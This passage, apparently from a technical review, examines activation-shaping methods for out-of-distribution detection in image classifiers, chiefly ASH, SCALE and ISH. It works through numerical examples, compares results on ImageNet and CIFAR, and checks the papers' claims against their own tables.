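The variants differ in what they do with the survivors. Let s₁ be the sum of the image's activations before pruning, s₂ the sum after pruning, and n the number of survivors. As an example, take ten activations:

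0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 3.0

With p = 80, only 1.8 and 3.0 survive, so s₁ = 8, s₂ = 4.8 and n = 2.

| Variant | A surviving activation h_j becomes | 1.8 and 3.0 become | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P (pruning) | h_j | 1.8 and 3.0 | 4.8 |
| ASH-B (binarizing) | s₁/n | 4.0 and 4.0 | 8.0 |
| ASH-S (scaling) | h_j · exp(s₁/s₂) | 9.5 and 15.9 | 25.4 |

ASH-B divides the original sum evenly among the remaining activations. ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums before and after pruning. Here the factor is exp(8/4.8), or about 5.3. It is never below e (about 2.7), because penultimate activations are not negative, so pruning can't increase their sum.

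The logits and the energy score then follow as before. For ASH-S, the logits are

$$f_k(x) = e^{s_1/s_2}\,\big(w_k \cdot h^{P}(x)\big) + b_k$$

where h^P(x) is the pruned feature vector. Suppose pruning leaves two classes with logits of 2 and 1, and the constants b_k are zero. The factor of 5.3 turns them into 10.6 and 5.3, and the energy score rises from 2.31 to 10.59. If every image had the same factor, all the scores would grow roughly in proportion and their order would hardly change. The scaling can therefore improve detection only because s₁/s₂ differs between images.

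ASH needs no statistics from the training data, whereas ReAct and DICE both use the ID training activations. In the code published by Djurisic and colleagues, ASH is added to a network with a single line of code between the average-pooling layer and the classifier.

An independent implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.ash*, gives the same results on the ten numbers. Its documentation describes ASH as removing the highest activations, but the code correctly keeps them. The code defaults to ASH-S with p = 65, well below the 90 that worked best on ImageNet.

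### Results on ImageNet

The table shows FPR95 in percent for the four usual OOD sets with a ResNet-50, and the average for MobileNet-v2 in the last column.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 62.39 |
| ASH-P | 44.57 | 52.88 | 61.79 | 42.06 | 50.32 | 57.15 |
| ASH-B | 14.21 | 22.08 | 33.45 | 21.17 | 22.73 | 35.66 |
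| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 | 38.67 |
| DICE + ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 | 31.64 |

On the ResNet-50, pruning alone lowers the average by about 8 points, while ASH-B and ASH-S lower it by almost 36. The two variants have nearly the same average, but ASH-S is better on plants and textures, and ASH-B is better on the two scene sets.

Djurisic and colleagues state that ASH beats the earlier methods on all four datasets. This holds for ASH-B, although its lead over ReAct on Places is only 0.4 points. It doesn't hold for ASH-S, which has a worse FPR95 than ReAct on SUN (27.98% against 24.20%) and Places (39.78% against 33.85%). ASH-S has the better average only because of Textures, where its FPR95 is 11.93% and ReAct's is 47.30%.

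On MobileNet-v2, DICE combined with ReAct did better than every ASH variant, at 31.64% compared with 35.66% for ASH-B. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because Djurisic and colleagues reported the best of nine pairs of settings for it but reused ASH's percentiles from the ResNet-50.

### Results on CIFAR

For CIFAR, they used a DenseNet-101 and the six OOD sets from the earlier experiments. The averages were:

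| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 26.55% | 68.45% | 94.57% | 81.19% |
| DICE | 20.83% | 49.72% | 95.24% | 87.23% |
| ASH-P | 23.45% | 64.53% | 95.22% | 82.71% |
| ASH-B | 20.23% | 48.73% | 96.02% | 88.04% |
| ASH-S | 15.05% | 41.40% | 96.61% | 90.02% |

ASH-S is clearly the best of these. ASH-B has about the same FPR95 as DICE, since the differences of 0.6 and 1.0 points are smaller than DICE's reported standard deviations (1.58 and 1.69). The paper's claim that all ASH variants "profoundly outperform existing baselines" is wrong for ASH-P, which does worse than DICE on both datasets and worse than ODIN (58.14%) and Mahalanobis (55.37%) on CIFAR-100.

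The averages also hide a set on which ASH-S makes detection worse. The appendix to *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives these FPR95 values for the energy score without ASH-S and then with it:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 40.61% → 6.51% | 87.46% → 25.02% |
| Textures | 56.12% → 24.34% | 84.15% → 34.02% |
| LSUN-Crop | 3.81% → 0.90% | 14.72% → 5.52% |
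| LSUN-Resize | 9.28% → 4.96% | 70.65% → 51.33% |
| iSUN | 10.07% → 5.17% | 74.54% → 46.67% |
| Places365 | 39.40% → 48.45% | 79.20% → 85.86% |

On CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures account for about 70% of the total improvement. On Places365, ASH-S raises FPR95 by 9 points for CIFAR-10 and by almost 7 for CIFAR-100, and lowers AUROC for both. This doesn't happen with ImageNet networks on Places, so ASH-S is not bad at detecting scenes in general. But someone using a CIFAR network who expects ordinary photographs of scenes would do better with the plain energy score.

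All of these sets are fairly unlike CIFAR. Djurisic and colleagues ran one near-OOD test, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. ASH-S again improved AUROC, though accuracy dropped slightly. They compared it only with the softmax and energy scores.

### The cost in classification accuracy

If the network also uses the shaped activations to predict the class, some predictions change. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 is 76.13% accurate without ASH. With ASH-P or ASH-S, accuracy is 76.01% at p = 65, 74.98% at p = 90 and 64.98% at p = 99. At p = 90, the network loses nine tenths of its final features but only about one point of accuracy, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the paper.

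ASH-P and ASH-S have the same accuracy because multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, apart from any effect of the constants b_k. Scaling does change the softmax probabilities. Doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 raises the largest probability from 0.936 to 0.997, although the classes stay in the same order. The paper's explanation that scaling leaves the softmax output unaffected therefore isn't quite right.

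ASH-B's accuracy, by contrast, is highest when it removes 80% to 90% of the activations. With no pruning, it would replace every activation with the image's average activation. The feature vectors of different images would then differ only in scale, and the network could no longer tell the classes apart. At p = 65, the setting used for the main ImageNet results, accuracy is 74.12%.

ReAct's clipping lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' network from 75.08% to 73.75%, a loss of 1.33 points. ASH-S loses only slightly less, 1.15 points at p = 90, and ASH-B loses more, 2.01 points at p = 65. Djurisic and colleagues present ASH as much gentler than ReAct, but they give ReAct's starting accuracy as 76.13%, which inflates its loss to 2.38 points.

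At p = 70, ASH-S would lose little accuracy and still have an FPR95 of 31.64%, about the same as ReAct's best result. A system that computes the class from the original activations loses no accuracy with either method. The summary on the project page for *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* states that "accuracy is not affected", which is true only for such a system or for light pruning.

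### How the survivors' values matter

Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the exponential factor in ASH-S with the plain ratio s₁/s₂. In the example with ten activations, the ratio is 1.67, so 1.8 and 3.0 become 3.0 and 5.0, and the sum returns to 8. With p = 90 on the ResNet-50, the results were:

| OOD set | FPR95, factor s₁/s₂ | FPR95, factor exp(s₁/s₂) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 23.68% | 11.49% |
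| SUN | 44.03% | 27.98% |
| Places | 54.92% | 39.78% |
| Textures | 24.24% | 11.93% |
| Average | 36.72% | 22.80% |

The exponential exaggerates differences between images. If s₁/s₂ is 1.5 for one image and 2.0 for another, the plain factors differ by a third, but the exponential factors are 4.5 and 7.4, a difference of about 65%. The exponential's better result suggests that the ratio s₁/s₂ carries information about whether an image is OOD.

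ASH-B at p = 90 keeps the same activations as ASH-S with the plain ratio and gives them the same total, but makes them all equal. Its FPR95 is 27.58%, about 9 points better. So when the total is fixed, differences in size among the kept activations seem to make detection worse. This agrees with the evidence from ReAct that a few extreme activations distort the energy score. It also partly resolves the apparent contradiction between ReAct and ASH, because ASH-B keeps the units with the largest activations but prevents any one of them from being larger than the others.

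To find out how little of an image's feature vector detection needs, Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH-RAND, which prunes as usual and then replaces each remaining activation with a random number between 0 and 10.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-RAND, p = 65 | 45.37% | 90.80% | 72.16% |
| ASH-RAND, p = 80 | 51.24% | 89.94% | 73.57% |
| ASH-RAND, p = 90 | 59.35% | 87.88% | 73.51% |
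| ASH-B, p = 65 | 22.73% | 95.06% | 74.12% |

ASH-RAND keeps no information about the image except which units survived. This is enough for 72% to 74% accuracy over a thousand classes, and at p = 65 its FPR95 is 13 points lower than the ordinary energy score's. The paper states that ASH-RAND consistently beats energy, softmax and ODIN, but at p = 90 its FPR95 is slightly worse than the energy score's 58.41%.

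At p = 65, ASH-B has half the FPR95 of ASH-RAND, although both methods discard the survivors' individual values. The difference could arise because ASH-RAND adds noise to the logits, because it discards the image's total activation s₁, which ASH-B keeps, or both. Setting every survivor to the same constant for all images would have separated the two explanations.

### One cut-off per image or one for all

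ReAct uses a single cut-off for all images, so Djurisic and colleagues tried one for ASH, calculating t from the activations across the whole training set. The table shows FPR95 on the ResNet-50 for each kind of cut-off.

| p | ASH-S, per image | ASH-S, global | ASH-B, per image | ASH-B, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 40.49% | 44.24% | 45.43% | 41.70% |
| 95 | 25.97% | 49.94% | 32.64% | 44.38% |
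| 90 | 22.80% | 54.74% | 27.58% | 48.25% |
| 80 | 26.59% | 60.84% | 24.04% | 53.63% |
| 70 | 31.64% | 64.68% | 22.39% | 60.19% |

The per-image cut-off is far better than the global one at almost every setting. The paper says it always is, but the global one is better for ASH-B at p = 99. With a global cut-off, ASH-S loses most of its benefit, and below about p = 85 it does worse than the plain energy score.

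The formula for ASH-S suggests one reason why a global cut-off hurts detection. Suppose the cut-off is 2, and an image's activations sum to 8 but only one of them, 2.1, exceeds the cut-off. ASH-S then multiplies that activation by exp(8/2.1), or about 45, which raises it to about 95. An image with weak activations could therefore get an extremely high energy score. A per-image cut-off prevents this by always keeping the same share of the activations. The argument doesn't apply to ASH-B, which always preserves the original sum, and the global cut-off does hurt ASH-B less at most settings.

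### Placement in earlier layers

All the results so far come from applying ASH to the penultimate activations. Djurisic and colleagues also tried it at the end of each of ResNet-50's four blocks, just before the final ReLU.

| Placement | Variant, p = 90 | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ASH | none | 58.41% | 76.13% |
| First block | ASH-P | 93.55% | 28.57% |
| Second block | ASH-P | 70.45% | 62.78% |
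| Third block | ASH-P | 63.38% | 75.36% |
| Third block | ASH-S | 98.51% | 5.21% |
| Fourth block | ASH-S | 34.69% | 75.83% |
| Fourth block | ASH-B | 33.74% | 75.70% |
| Penultimate activations | ASH-S | 22.80% | 74.98% |

Applying ASH in the first three blocks makes detection worse than not using it. The paper lists flexible placement among ASH's advantages over ReAct, but the experiment supports placing it only in the last (fourth) block or on the penultimate activations. The fourth block could be a reasonable compromise for someone who wants to run the network just once, since accuracy drops by only 0.3 points with ASH-S.

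The most striking result is in the third block, where adding the scaling step reduces accuracy from 75% to 5%. Pruning less hardly helps, since at p = 70 accuracy is still only 19% and FPR95 is 97.72%. The paper gives no reason, but the later layers probably don't work properly on the rescaled values. The third block's output passes through another whole block, whose BatchNorm layers use statistics stored for activations of the usual size. Scaling the penultimate activations avoids this problem because only one linear layer follows, and it preserves the order of the classes when its inputs grow.

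Activations before a ReLU can be negative, so the sum s₁ can be small or negative while s₂ is positive. If s₁ is negative, the factor exp(s₁/s₂) shrinks the surviving activations instead of enlarging them. For example, with s₁ = −10 and s₂ = 5, the factor is 0.14. Applying ASH-S in an earlier layer is therefore rather different from applying it to the penultimate activations.

### Combining ASH with other scores

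ASH also improved most other scores on the ImageNet ResNet-50. These FPR95 values come from the authors' own runs, so some differ slightly from the published ones:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 48.69% → 48.86% | 80.06% → 76.04% | 64.76% → 37.86% |
| ODIN | 25.71% → 15.38% | 64.87% → 38.54% | 50.80% → 28.59% |
| Energy score | 26.59% → 15.05% | 68.29% → 41.40% | 57.47% → 22.80% |
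| Energy score with ReAct | 29.00% → 16.35% | 69.94% → 41.64% | 31.43% → 24.88% |

Adding ASH to ReAct helps, as the last row shows, but the combination has a higher FPR95 than ASH alone on all three datasets, so there is little reason to clip as well. ASH doesn't improve the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and improves it only a little on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the improvement is 27 points. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so ASH must change those differences on ImageNet. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the variant and the percentile differ between them.

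The appendix also combines ASH with KNN, a detector that scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in feature space, without using the logits. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ASH-S at best reduced FPR95 from 28.49% to 26.90%. The effect of ASH-B depended on its one setting, p. It reduced FPR95 to 21.53% at p = 40 but raised it to 35.12% at p = 65.

### How was the percentile chosen?

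For the main results on ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues set p to 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. They used 95 for both ASH-B and ASH-S on CIFAR-10, and 85 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S on CIFAR-100. They call the ASH-B and ASH-S settings the best-performing ones and name no validation data, so they probably chose these settings from test-set results. Sun and colleagues had used noise images to choose ReAct's percentile.

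This probably matters little for the ResNet-50. FPR95 for ASH-S stays between about 22.8% and 24.6% from p = 85 to p = 94, so a rough guess at p would have done nearly as well. For ASH-B, p = 70 gives 22.39%, slightly better than the published 22.73%.

Other ImageNet networks are less forgiving:

| Network | Energy score | ASH-B, p = 65 | ASH-B, p = 90 | ASH-S, p = 90 | ASH-S, p = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
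| DenseNet-121 | 50.40% | 47.08% | 30.38% | 30.30% | – |
| VGG-16 | 54.33% | 32.20% | – | 52.09% | 41.49% |

Copying the ResNet-50 settings would give almost no benefit from ASH-B on DenseNet-121 or from ASH-S on VGG-16. Both variants can work well on a new network, but choosing the right variant and p requires some OOD data or a substitute for it.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned ASH's percentile on three such substitutes: noise images, ID images with small adversarial changes, and held-out classes. For the held-out classes, they retrained the network several times with some classes left out and treated those classes as OOD. They then tested on the OpenOOD sets.

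On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the choice of substitute made little difference, with average AUROCs of 87.6%, 88.6% and 88.4%. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the averages were 77.9%, 81.0% and 79.8%. The ResNet-18's largest gap was on SVHN, where noise gave 73.33% and adversarial images gave 80.98%, but standard deviations of 3 to 7 points make that gap uncertain. No substitute was best in every case. Mondal and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors can change with the OOD set used for tuning, so small leads in published tables may partly reflect how each method was tuned.

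### The conjecture of redundant features

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that ASH works because modern networks have far more parameters than they need and so "overdo" representation learning, leaving many features redundant for classification. They suggest that these extra features may help a network generalize but make it worse at telling familiar data from unfamiliar data. ASH would then be a cleaning step after training. They also describe ASH-P as a ReLU with a higher cut-off that adapts to each image.

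The accuracy results support the first half of the conjecture, since the network classifies almost as well with a tenth of its features. They don't show that the discarded features harm detection. ASH-P tests that idea most directly because it only removes features, and it achieves less than a quarter of ASH-S's improvement on the ResNet-50. Redundancy also can't explain why the exponential factor works much better than the plain ratio, since both keep the same features.

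The researchers who developed ASH published a call alongside their paper for explanations of why it works and for tests in other fields, such as language models, and offered to collaborate with those who answered. Xu, Chen and colleagues later argued in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (2024) that the benefit comes from scaling, not pruning.

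## Does ASH work by pruning or by scaling?

ReAct lowers an image's largest activations and ASH removes the smallest, yet both improve detection. Xu and colleagues explain this by separately analyzing the two steps of ASH-S, the variant that prunes an image's activations and then multiplies the remaining ones by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums before and after pruning. They conclude that the scaling improves detection and the pruning makes it worse. Their method, SCALE, therefore scales the activations without pruning them.

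### Each step on its own

Xu and colleagues measured AUROC for each step at a range of percentiles p, using an ImageNet ResNet-50. Pruning alone lowered AUROC steadily as p rose. With scaling alone, AUROC rose until p reached about 85, then fell. ASH, which does both, was in between.

Results on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures suggest a different conclusion about pruning. The first three rows below come from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the last comes from Xu and colleagues. The networks have nearly the same accuracy.

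| Steps applied | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (energy score) | 57.47% | 87.05% |
| Pruning only (ASH-P, p = 60) | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| Pruning and scaling (ASH-S, p = 90) | 22.80% | 95.12% |
| Scaling only (SCALE) | 20.05% | 95.71% |

Scaling accounts for most of the improvement here too, but pruning alone lowered FPR95 by about 7 points. The 57.47% baseline comes from Djurisic and colleagues' own run of the energy score, so a weak baseline doesn't explain this drop.

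The choice of OOD sets could explain part of the conflict. In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared ASH-P at p = 60 with the plain energy score on eight OOD sets. Pruning raised AUROC by 1 to 4 points on all eight. These include iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, the three far-OOD sets on which Xu and colleagues tested SCALE. If pruning at p = 60 did lower AUROC in the SCALE tests, the most likely cause is the near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

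The pruning percentile may also matter, since light pruning could help and heavier pruning could undo the benefit. On CIFAR, however, ASH-P beat the energy score at p = 90 for CIFAR-10 and p = 80 for CIFAR-100, so the claim that pruning harms detection is too general. We can be more confident that pruning stops helping once the activations are also scaled.

### Why in-distribution images get a larger factor

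The factor exp(s₁/s₂) depends on how evenly an image's activations are spread. The ten activations used earlier to illustrate ASH sum to 8, with more than half of the total in the two largest (1.8 and 3.0). A flatter vector with the same sum is

0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2

At p = 80, the two vectors compare as follows:

| | Peaked vector | Flat vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations, s₁ | 8 | 8 |
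| Sum of the two largest, s₂ | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Share lost to pruning | 40% | 72.5% |
| Factor exp(s₁/s₂) | 5.3 | 38 |

If both images have a largest logit of 2 and the constants b_k are zero, scaling raises these logits to about 10.6 and 76. The factor doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, because doubling every activation doubles both sums.

Xu and colleagues argue that ID images tend to have flatter activation vectors than OOD images. They model each activation as a rectified Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as in the analysis of ReAct. Their proposition is that if μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images, there is a range of percentiles at which the top activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID images, which makes their scaling factor larger.

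Under this model, the share held by the top activations is approximately

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} \approx (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma + C(p)}{\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad C(p) = \frac{\phi(z_p)}{1-p}$$

with p written as a fraction. Here φ and Φ are again the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and z_p is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. C(p) is the average of the values above z_p. The numerator of the large fraction is therefore the mean of the top activations in units of σ, and the denominator is the mean of all the activations. At p = 0.85, the formula gives:

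| μ/σ | Share held by the top 15% | s₁/s₂ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 35% | 2.83 | 17 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.77 | 43 |

The published proof uses two rough approximations. It drops the term φ(γ), which at γ = 0.5 is larger than the term it keeps, and it uses an expansion that is accurate only when C(p) is much smaller than γ. Neither is needed, because differentiating the exact expression shows that the share falls as γ rises at every percentile whose cut-off is above zero. So if the model is right, the proposition holds more widely than the proof suggests.

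The theory doesn't explain why scaling performs worse above p = 85. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to C(p), which they say starts to fall near p = 95. But by their formula, C(p) keeps rising, from 1.55 at p = 85 to 2.06 at p = 95 and 2.67 at p = 99. Their other explanation is more plausible, that the scaling factor becomes unreliable because few activations contribute to s₂, only about 102 of the 2,048 at p = 95.

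### How well the assumptions hold

To check the Gaussian assumption, Xu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each image's activations before the ReLU. The average p-values (unrelated to the percentile p) were 0.296 for ImageNet, 0.262 for SSB-hard, 0.181 for NINCO, 0.155 for OpenImage-O, 0.099 for Textures and 0.083 for iNaturalist. They take values above 0.05 as confirmation, but this threshold is too generous because p-values would average about 0.5 if the activations were Gaussian. The low averages suggest that many images don't fit the Gaussian model, especially in the far-OOD sets. In addition, a ResNet-50 averages each feature over image positions after the ReLU, and these averages need not follow a rectified Gaussian.

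The second assumption, that μ/σ is higher for ID images, has better support. Xu and colleagues found this when they plotted the ratio for ID and OOD images. They also plotted s₁/s₂, and the histograms for ImageNet and iNaturalist were clearly separate. These histograms are more direct evidence than the Gaussian model, although iNaturalist is one of the easier OOD sets.

The assumption also fits the few very large activations that Sun and colleagues saw on OOD images. ReAct clips these peaks. ASH-S and SCALE leave them in place but apply a small scaling factor to any image whose total activation comes mostly from a few peaks. Both approaches penalise the same kind of image, although they change opposite ends of the activation range.

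The argument against pruning is weaker. If the top activations hold a smaller share of the total for ID images, pruning removes a larger share from ID images than from OOD images, as with the 72.5% and 40% above. Xu and colleagues infer that the energy score also falls more for ID images, relying on Sun and colleagues' argument that logits change in proportion to activations. This inference again leaves out which last-layer weights multiply the activations.

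Zhao and colleagues examined those weights in an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found that, for the class with the largest logit, activations below 0.5 often had negative weights. On average, the weights were more negative for ImageNet images than for iNaturalist images. Removing an activation of 0.4 with a weight of −0.5 raises the logit by 0.2. Pruning small activations can therefore raise the largest logit, and raise it more for ID images, even though it removes more of their total activation. This may be why ASH-P beat the energy score.

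### SCALE

SCALE computes the same factor as ASH-S but applies it to all the activations:

$$f_k(x) = e^{s_1/s_2}\,\big(w_k \cdot h(x)\big) + b_k$$

The percentile p now serves only to calculate the factor. Apart from the constants b_k, SCALE multiplies each image's logits by this factor, which is at least 2.7. At that size the largest logit usually dominates the log-sum-exp, so the score is close to the factor times the original largest logit. If that logit is positive, we can take logarithms:

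$$\log S(x) \approx \frac{s_1}{s_2} + \log \max_k f_k^{\text{before}}(x)$$

An image scores high if its activations are evenly spread and its largest logit is high. Increasing s₁/s₂ by 0.5 raises the score as much as increasing the largest logit by 65%.

Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5 and used its separate validation images to set p to 85 for both SCALE and ASH-S. Using the same p for both isolates the effect of pruning. The table shows FPR95 for a ResNet-50.

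| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 76.54% | 60.59% | 31.33% | 45.77% | 38.08% |
| ReAct | 77.57% | 55.92% | 16.73% | 29.63% | 32.58% |
| ASH-S | 70.80% | 53.26% | 11.02% | 10.90% | 28.60% |
| SCALE | 67.72% | 51.80% | 9.51% | 11.90% | 28.18% |

Dropping the pruning mainly helps on the near-OOD sets (SSB-hard and NINCO), where average AUROC rises from 79.63% to 81.36%. On the far-OOD sets it rises only from 96.47% to 96.53%, a gain of 0.06 points, although the paper's text gives 0.26. Xu and colleagues state that SCALE beats ASH-S on all datasets, but SCALE is slightly worse on Textures. Even with SCALE, the detector classifies two thirds of the SSB-hard images as in-distribution.

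On CIFAR, with the DenseNet-101 from the earlier tests, average FPR95 fell from 15.05% with ASH-S to 12.57% with SCALE for CIFAR-10, and from 41.40% to 38.99% for CIFAR-100. The results for Places365, the set on which ASH-S had made detection worse, show which step was responsible:

| ID data | Energy score | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.40% | 48.45% | 38.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.20% | 85.86% | 85.04% |

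For CIFAR-10, pruning caused the harm, which disappeared when pruning was removed. The harm for CIFAR-100 came almost entirely from scaling, so ID images don't always get the larger scaling factor.

### Can scaling change the predicted class?

Xu and colleagues say that SCALE is guaranteed to leave accuracy unchanged, because multiplying all activations by the same number preserves the order of the logits. But that order is guaranteed only if the constants b_k are equal for all classes, since the factor multiplies the activations but not the constants. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that rescaling the features changes the influence of the constants.

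For example, suppose the weighted sums w_k · h(x) for two classes are 1.0 and 1.2, and the constants are 0.5 and 0. The logits are then 1.5 and 1.2, so the network predicts the first class. If we multiply the weighted sums by 5, the logits become 5.5 and 6.0, and the prediction switches to the second class. Any factor above 2.5 causes this switch. SCALE's factor is at least 2.7, so SCALE would change the prediction for this image at any percentile.

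Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Reported accuracy is the same with and without SCALE, at 76.18% on ImageNet, 94.53% on CIFAR-10 and 75.04% on CIFAR-100. ASH-S reduced these to 75.51%, 94.02% and 71.65%. The constants in trained networks are probably small compared with the differences between logits. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that every prediction stayed the same, since a few could have changed from right to wrong and equally many from wrong to right.

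### ISH: using the factor in training

Xu and colleagues also use the factor to fine-tune a network, without any OOD images. They treat a training image's factor as a measure of how clearly in-distribution it is, and let images with large factors influence the last layer more. The method is called ISH, short for "intermediate tensor shaping", and works as follows:

1. The network processes a batch of training images as usual and computes the cross-entropy loss from the original activations.
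2. When it calculates the gradient for the last layer's weights, it multiplies each image's activations by that image's factor.
3. It updates the weights with this modified gradient.

If two images produce the same ordinary gradient but have s₁/s₂ ratios of 3.0 and 3.5, the second contributes 65% more to the update. The network's structure doesn't change, so any post hoc detector can still be applied. Xu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), trained it for 10 more with ISH, and then used SCALE for detection. The table compares this with AugMix and RegMixup, which train on altered or mixed images. AUROC is measured on the OpenOOD datasets.

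| Training | Epochs | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90 | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.13% |
| Longer ordinary training | 90 + 10 | 82.67% | 96.24% | 76.84% |
| RegMixup | 90 + 30 | 80.85% | 95.94% | 76.88% |
| AugMix | 180 | 83.55% | 95.99% | 77.64% |
| ISH | 90 + 10 | 84.01% | 96.79% | 76.74% |

ISH has the best AUROC in both groups. But about half of its near-OOD gain over the original network comes from training longer, which raised AUROC by 1.31 points, and ISH added another 1.34. ISH has a clearer effect on near-OOD FPR95. Longer training lowered it only from 59.76% to 59.25%, while ISH lowered it to 55.73%. Xu and colleagues also found that a very small weight decay, which limits how far weights grow, improves detection. If the longer ordinary training used a different weight decay, some of the difference between it and ISH comes from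 that setting. AugMix is still better for classification accuracy, but it needs much more training.

### Deriving the best shaping function

ReAct, ASH and SCALE all use rules designed by hand. Zhao and colleagues instead ask which rule would be best if we knew the OOD data. They consider functions that change each activation according to its own value, as ReAct does. The analysis behind VRA addressed a similar question using only average activations. Zhao and colleagues include the last layer's weights by working with contributions to the largest logit.

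They divide the range of activation values into 100 intervals of equal width. For each image, I_k is the total that activations in interval k contribute to the largest logit, ignoring the constant. The shaping function multiplies all activations in that interval by θ_k, so the largest logit becomes the sum of θ_k I_k, as long as the same class stays on top. They then maximise the average gap between ID and OOD images:

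$$\max_{\theta}\; \theta \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[I] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[I]\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta\| = \sqrt{K}$$

where K is now the number of intervals. Without the constraint, multiplying every θ_k by 10 would make the gap ten times as large without separating the images any better. The best θ points in the same direction as the difference in brackets. Each interval thus gets a multiplier proportional to how much more it contributes for ID images than for OOD images.

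An invented example with three intervals shows how this works:

| Activation values | ID contribution | OOD contribution | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.21 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.72 |
| Large | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the average largest logits grows from 3.5 to about 7. The function strengthens medium activations, ignores large ones and reverses the sign of small ones.

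Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in a ResNet-50, with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data. The best function reduced large activations, as ReAct and VRA do. VRA sets small activations to zero, but the best function made them negative, because for ID images they are multiplied by more negative weights. A function with only ten intervals gave most of the improvement. Even a single interval was far better than the plain energy score, although its only real effect was to remove the top and bottom 0.1% of activation values.

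The OOD data is unknown in practice, so a simplified function drops the OOD term and makes θ proportional to the average ID contributions alone. This hardly changes the result if the OOD contributions are smaller than the ID contributions but have nearly the same proportions. On seven of the eight OOD sets tested, the simplified function's AUROC was within 0.4 points of that of a function fitted to the OOD set itself. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, where the energy score is worse than chance, AUROC was 59.33% with the simplified function and 70.19% with the fitted one.

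The reported lengths and angles of the two vectors explain this exception. On ImageNet-O, the vector of average OOD contributions is 0.91 times as long as the ID vector, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99. Subtracting the OOD vector from the ID vector leaves about 0.10 of the ID vector's length along the ID direction and 0.13 at right angles to it, so the ID vector alone poorly matches the direction of the difference. On iNaturalist, the OOD vector is only 0.48 times as long as the ID vector, and the difference is about 0.53 along the ID direction and 0.12 at right angles. The simplification works less well when OOD images make nearly the same contributions as ID images, which is when detection is hardest.

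This solution is optimal only by its own criterion, and ASH-S detects better on the same ResNet-50. The averages over the eight sets are:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 60.97% | 81.01% |
| ReAct | 42.29% | 86.54% |
| Simplified optimal function | 39.75% | 88.56% |
| VRA | 37.97% | 88.58% |
| ASH-S | 34.70% | 90.25% |

The criterion accounts for the average gap but not for how widely the scores vary around their averages. It also excludes any method that treats an activation differently depending on the rest of the image. Zhao and colleagues call this a core limitation because ASH-S is such a method. We would expect ASH-S's lead if the factor s₁/s₂ carries information that no function of single activations can capture.

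### When the best shape depends on the OOD data

Mondal and colleagues come to a different view of the missing OOD data. In their information-theoretic framework, which also provided an argument for clipping, the best function depends on how OOD activations are distributed, so no single shape is best for all OOD data. Let Z be an activation, Z̃ its shaped value, and Y a label that records whether the image is OOD. They minimise

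$$L = -D(\tilde Z) + \alpha\,\big[\,I(Z;\tilde Z) - \beta\, I(\tilde Z; Y)\,\big]$$

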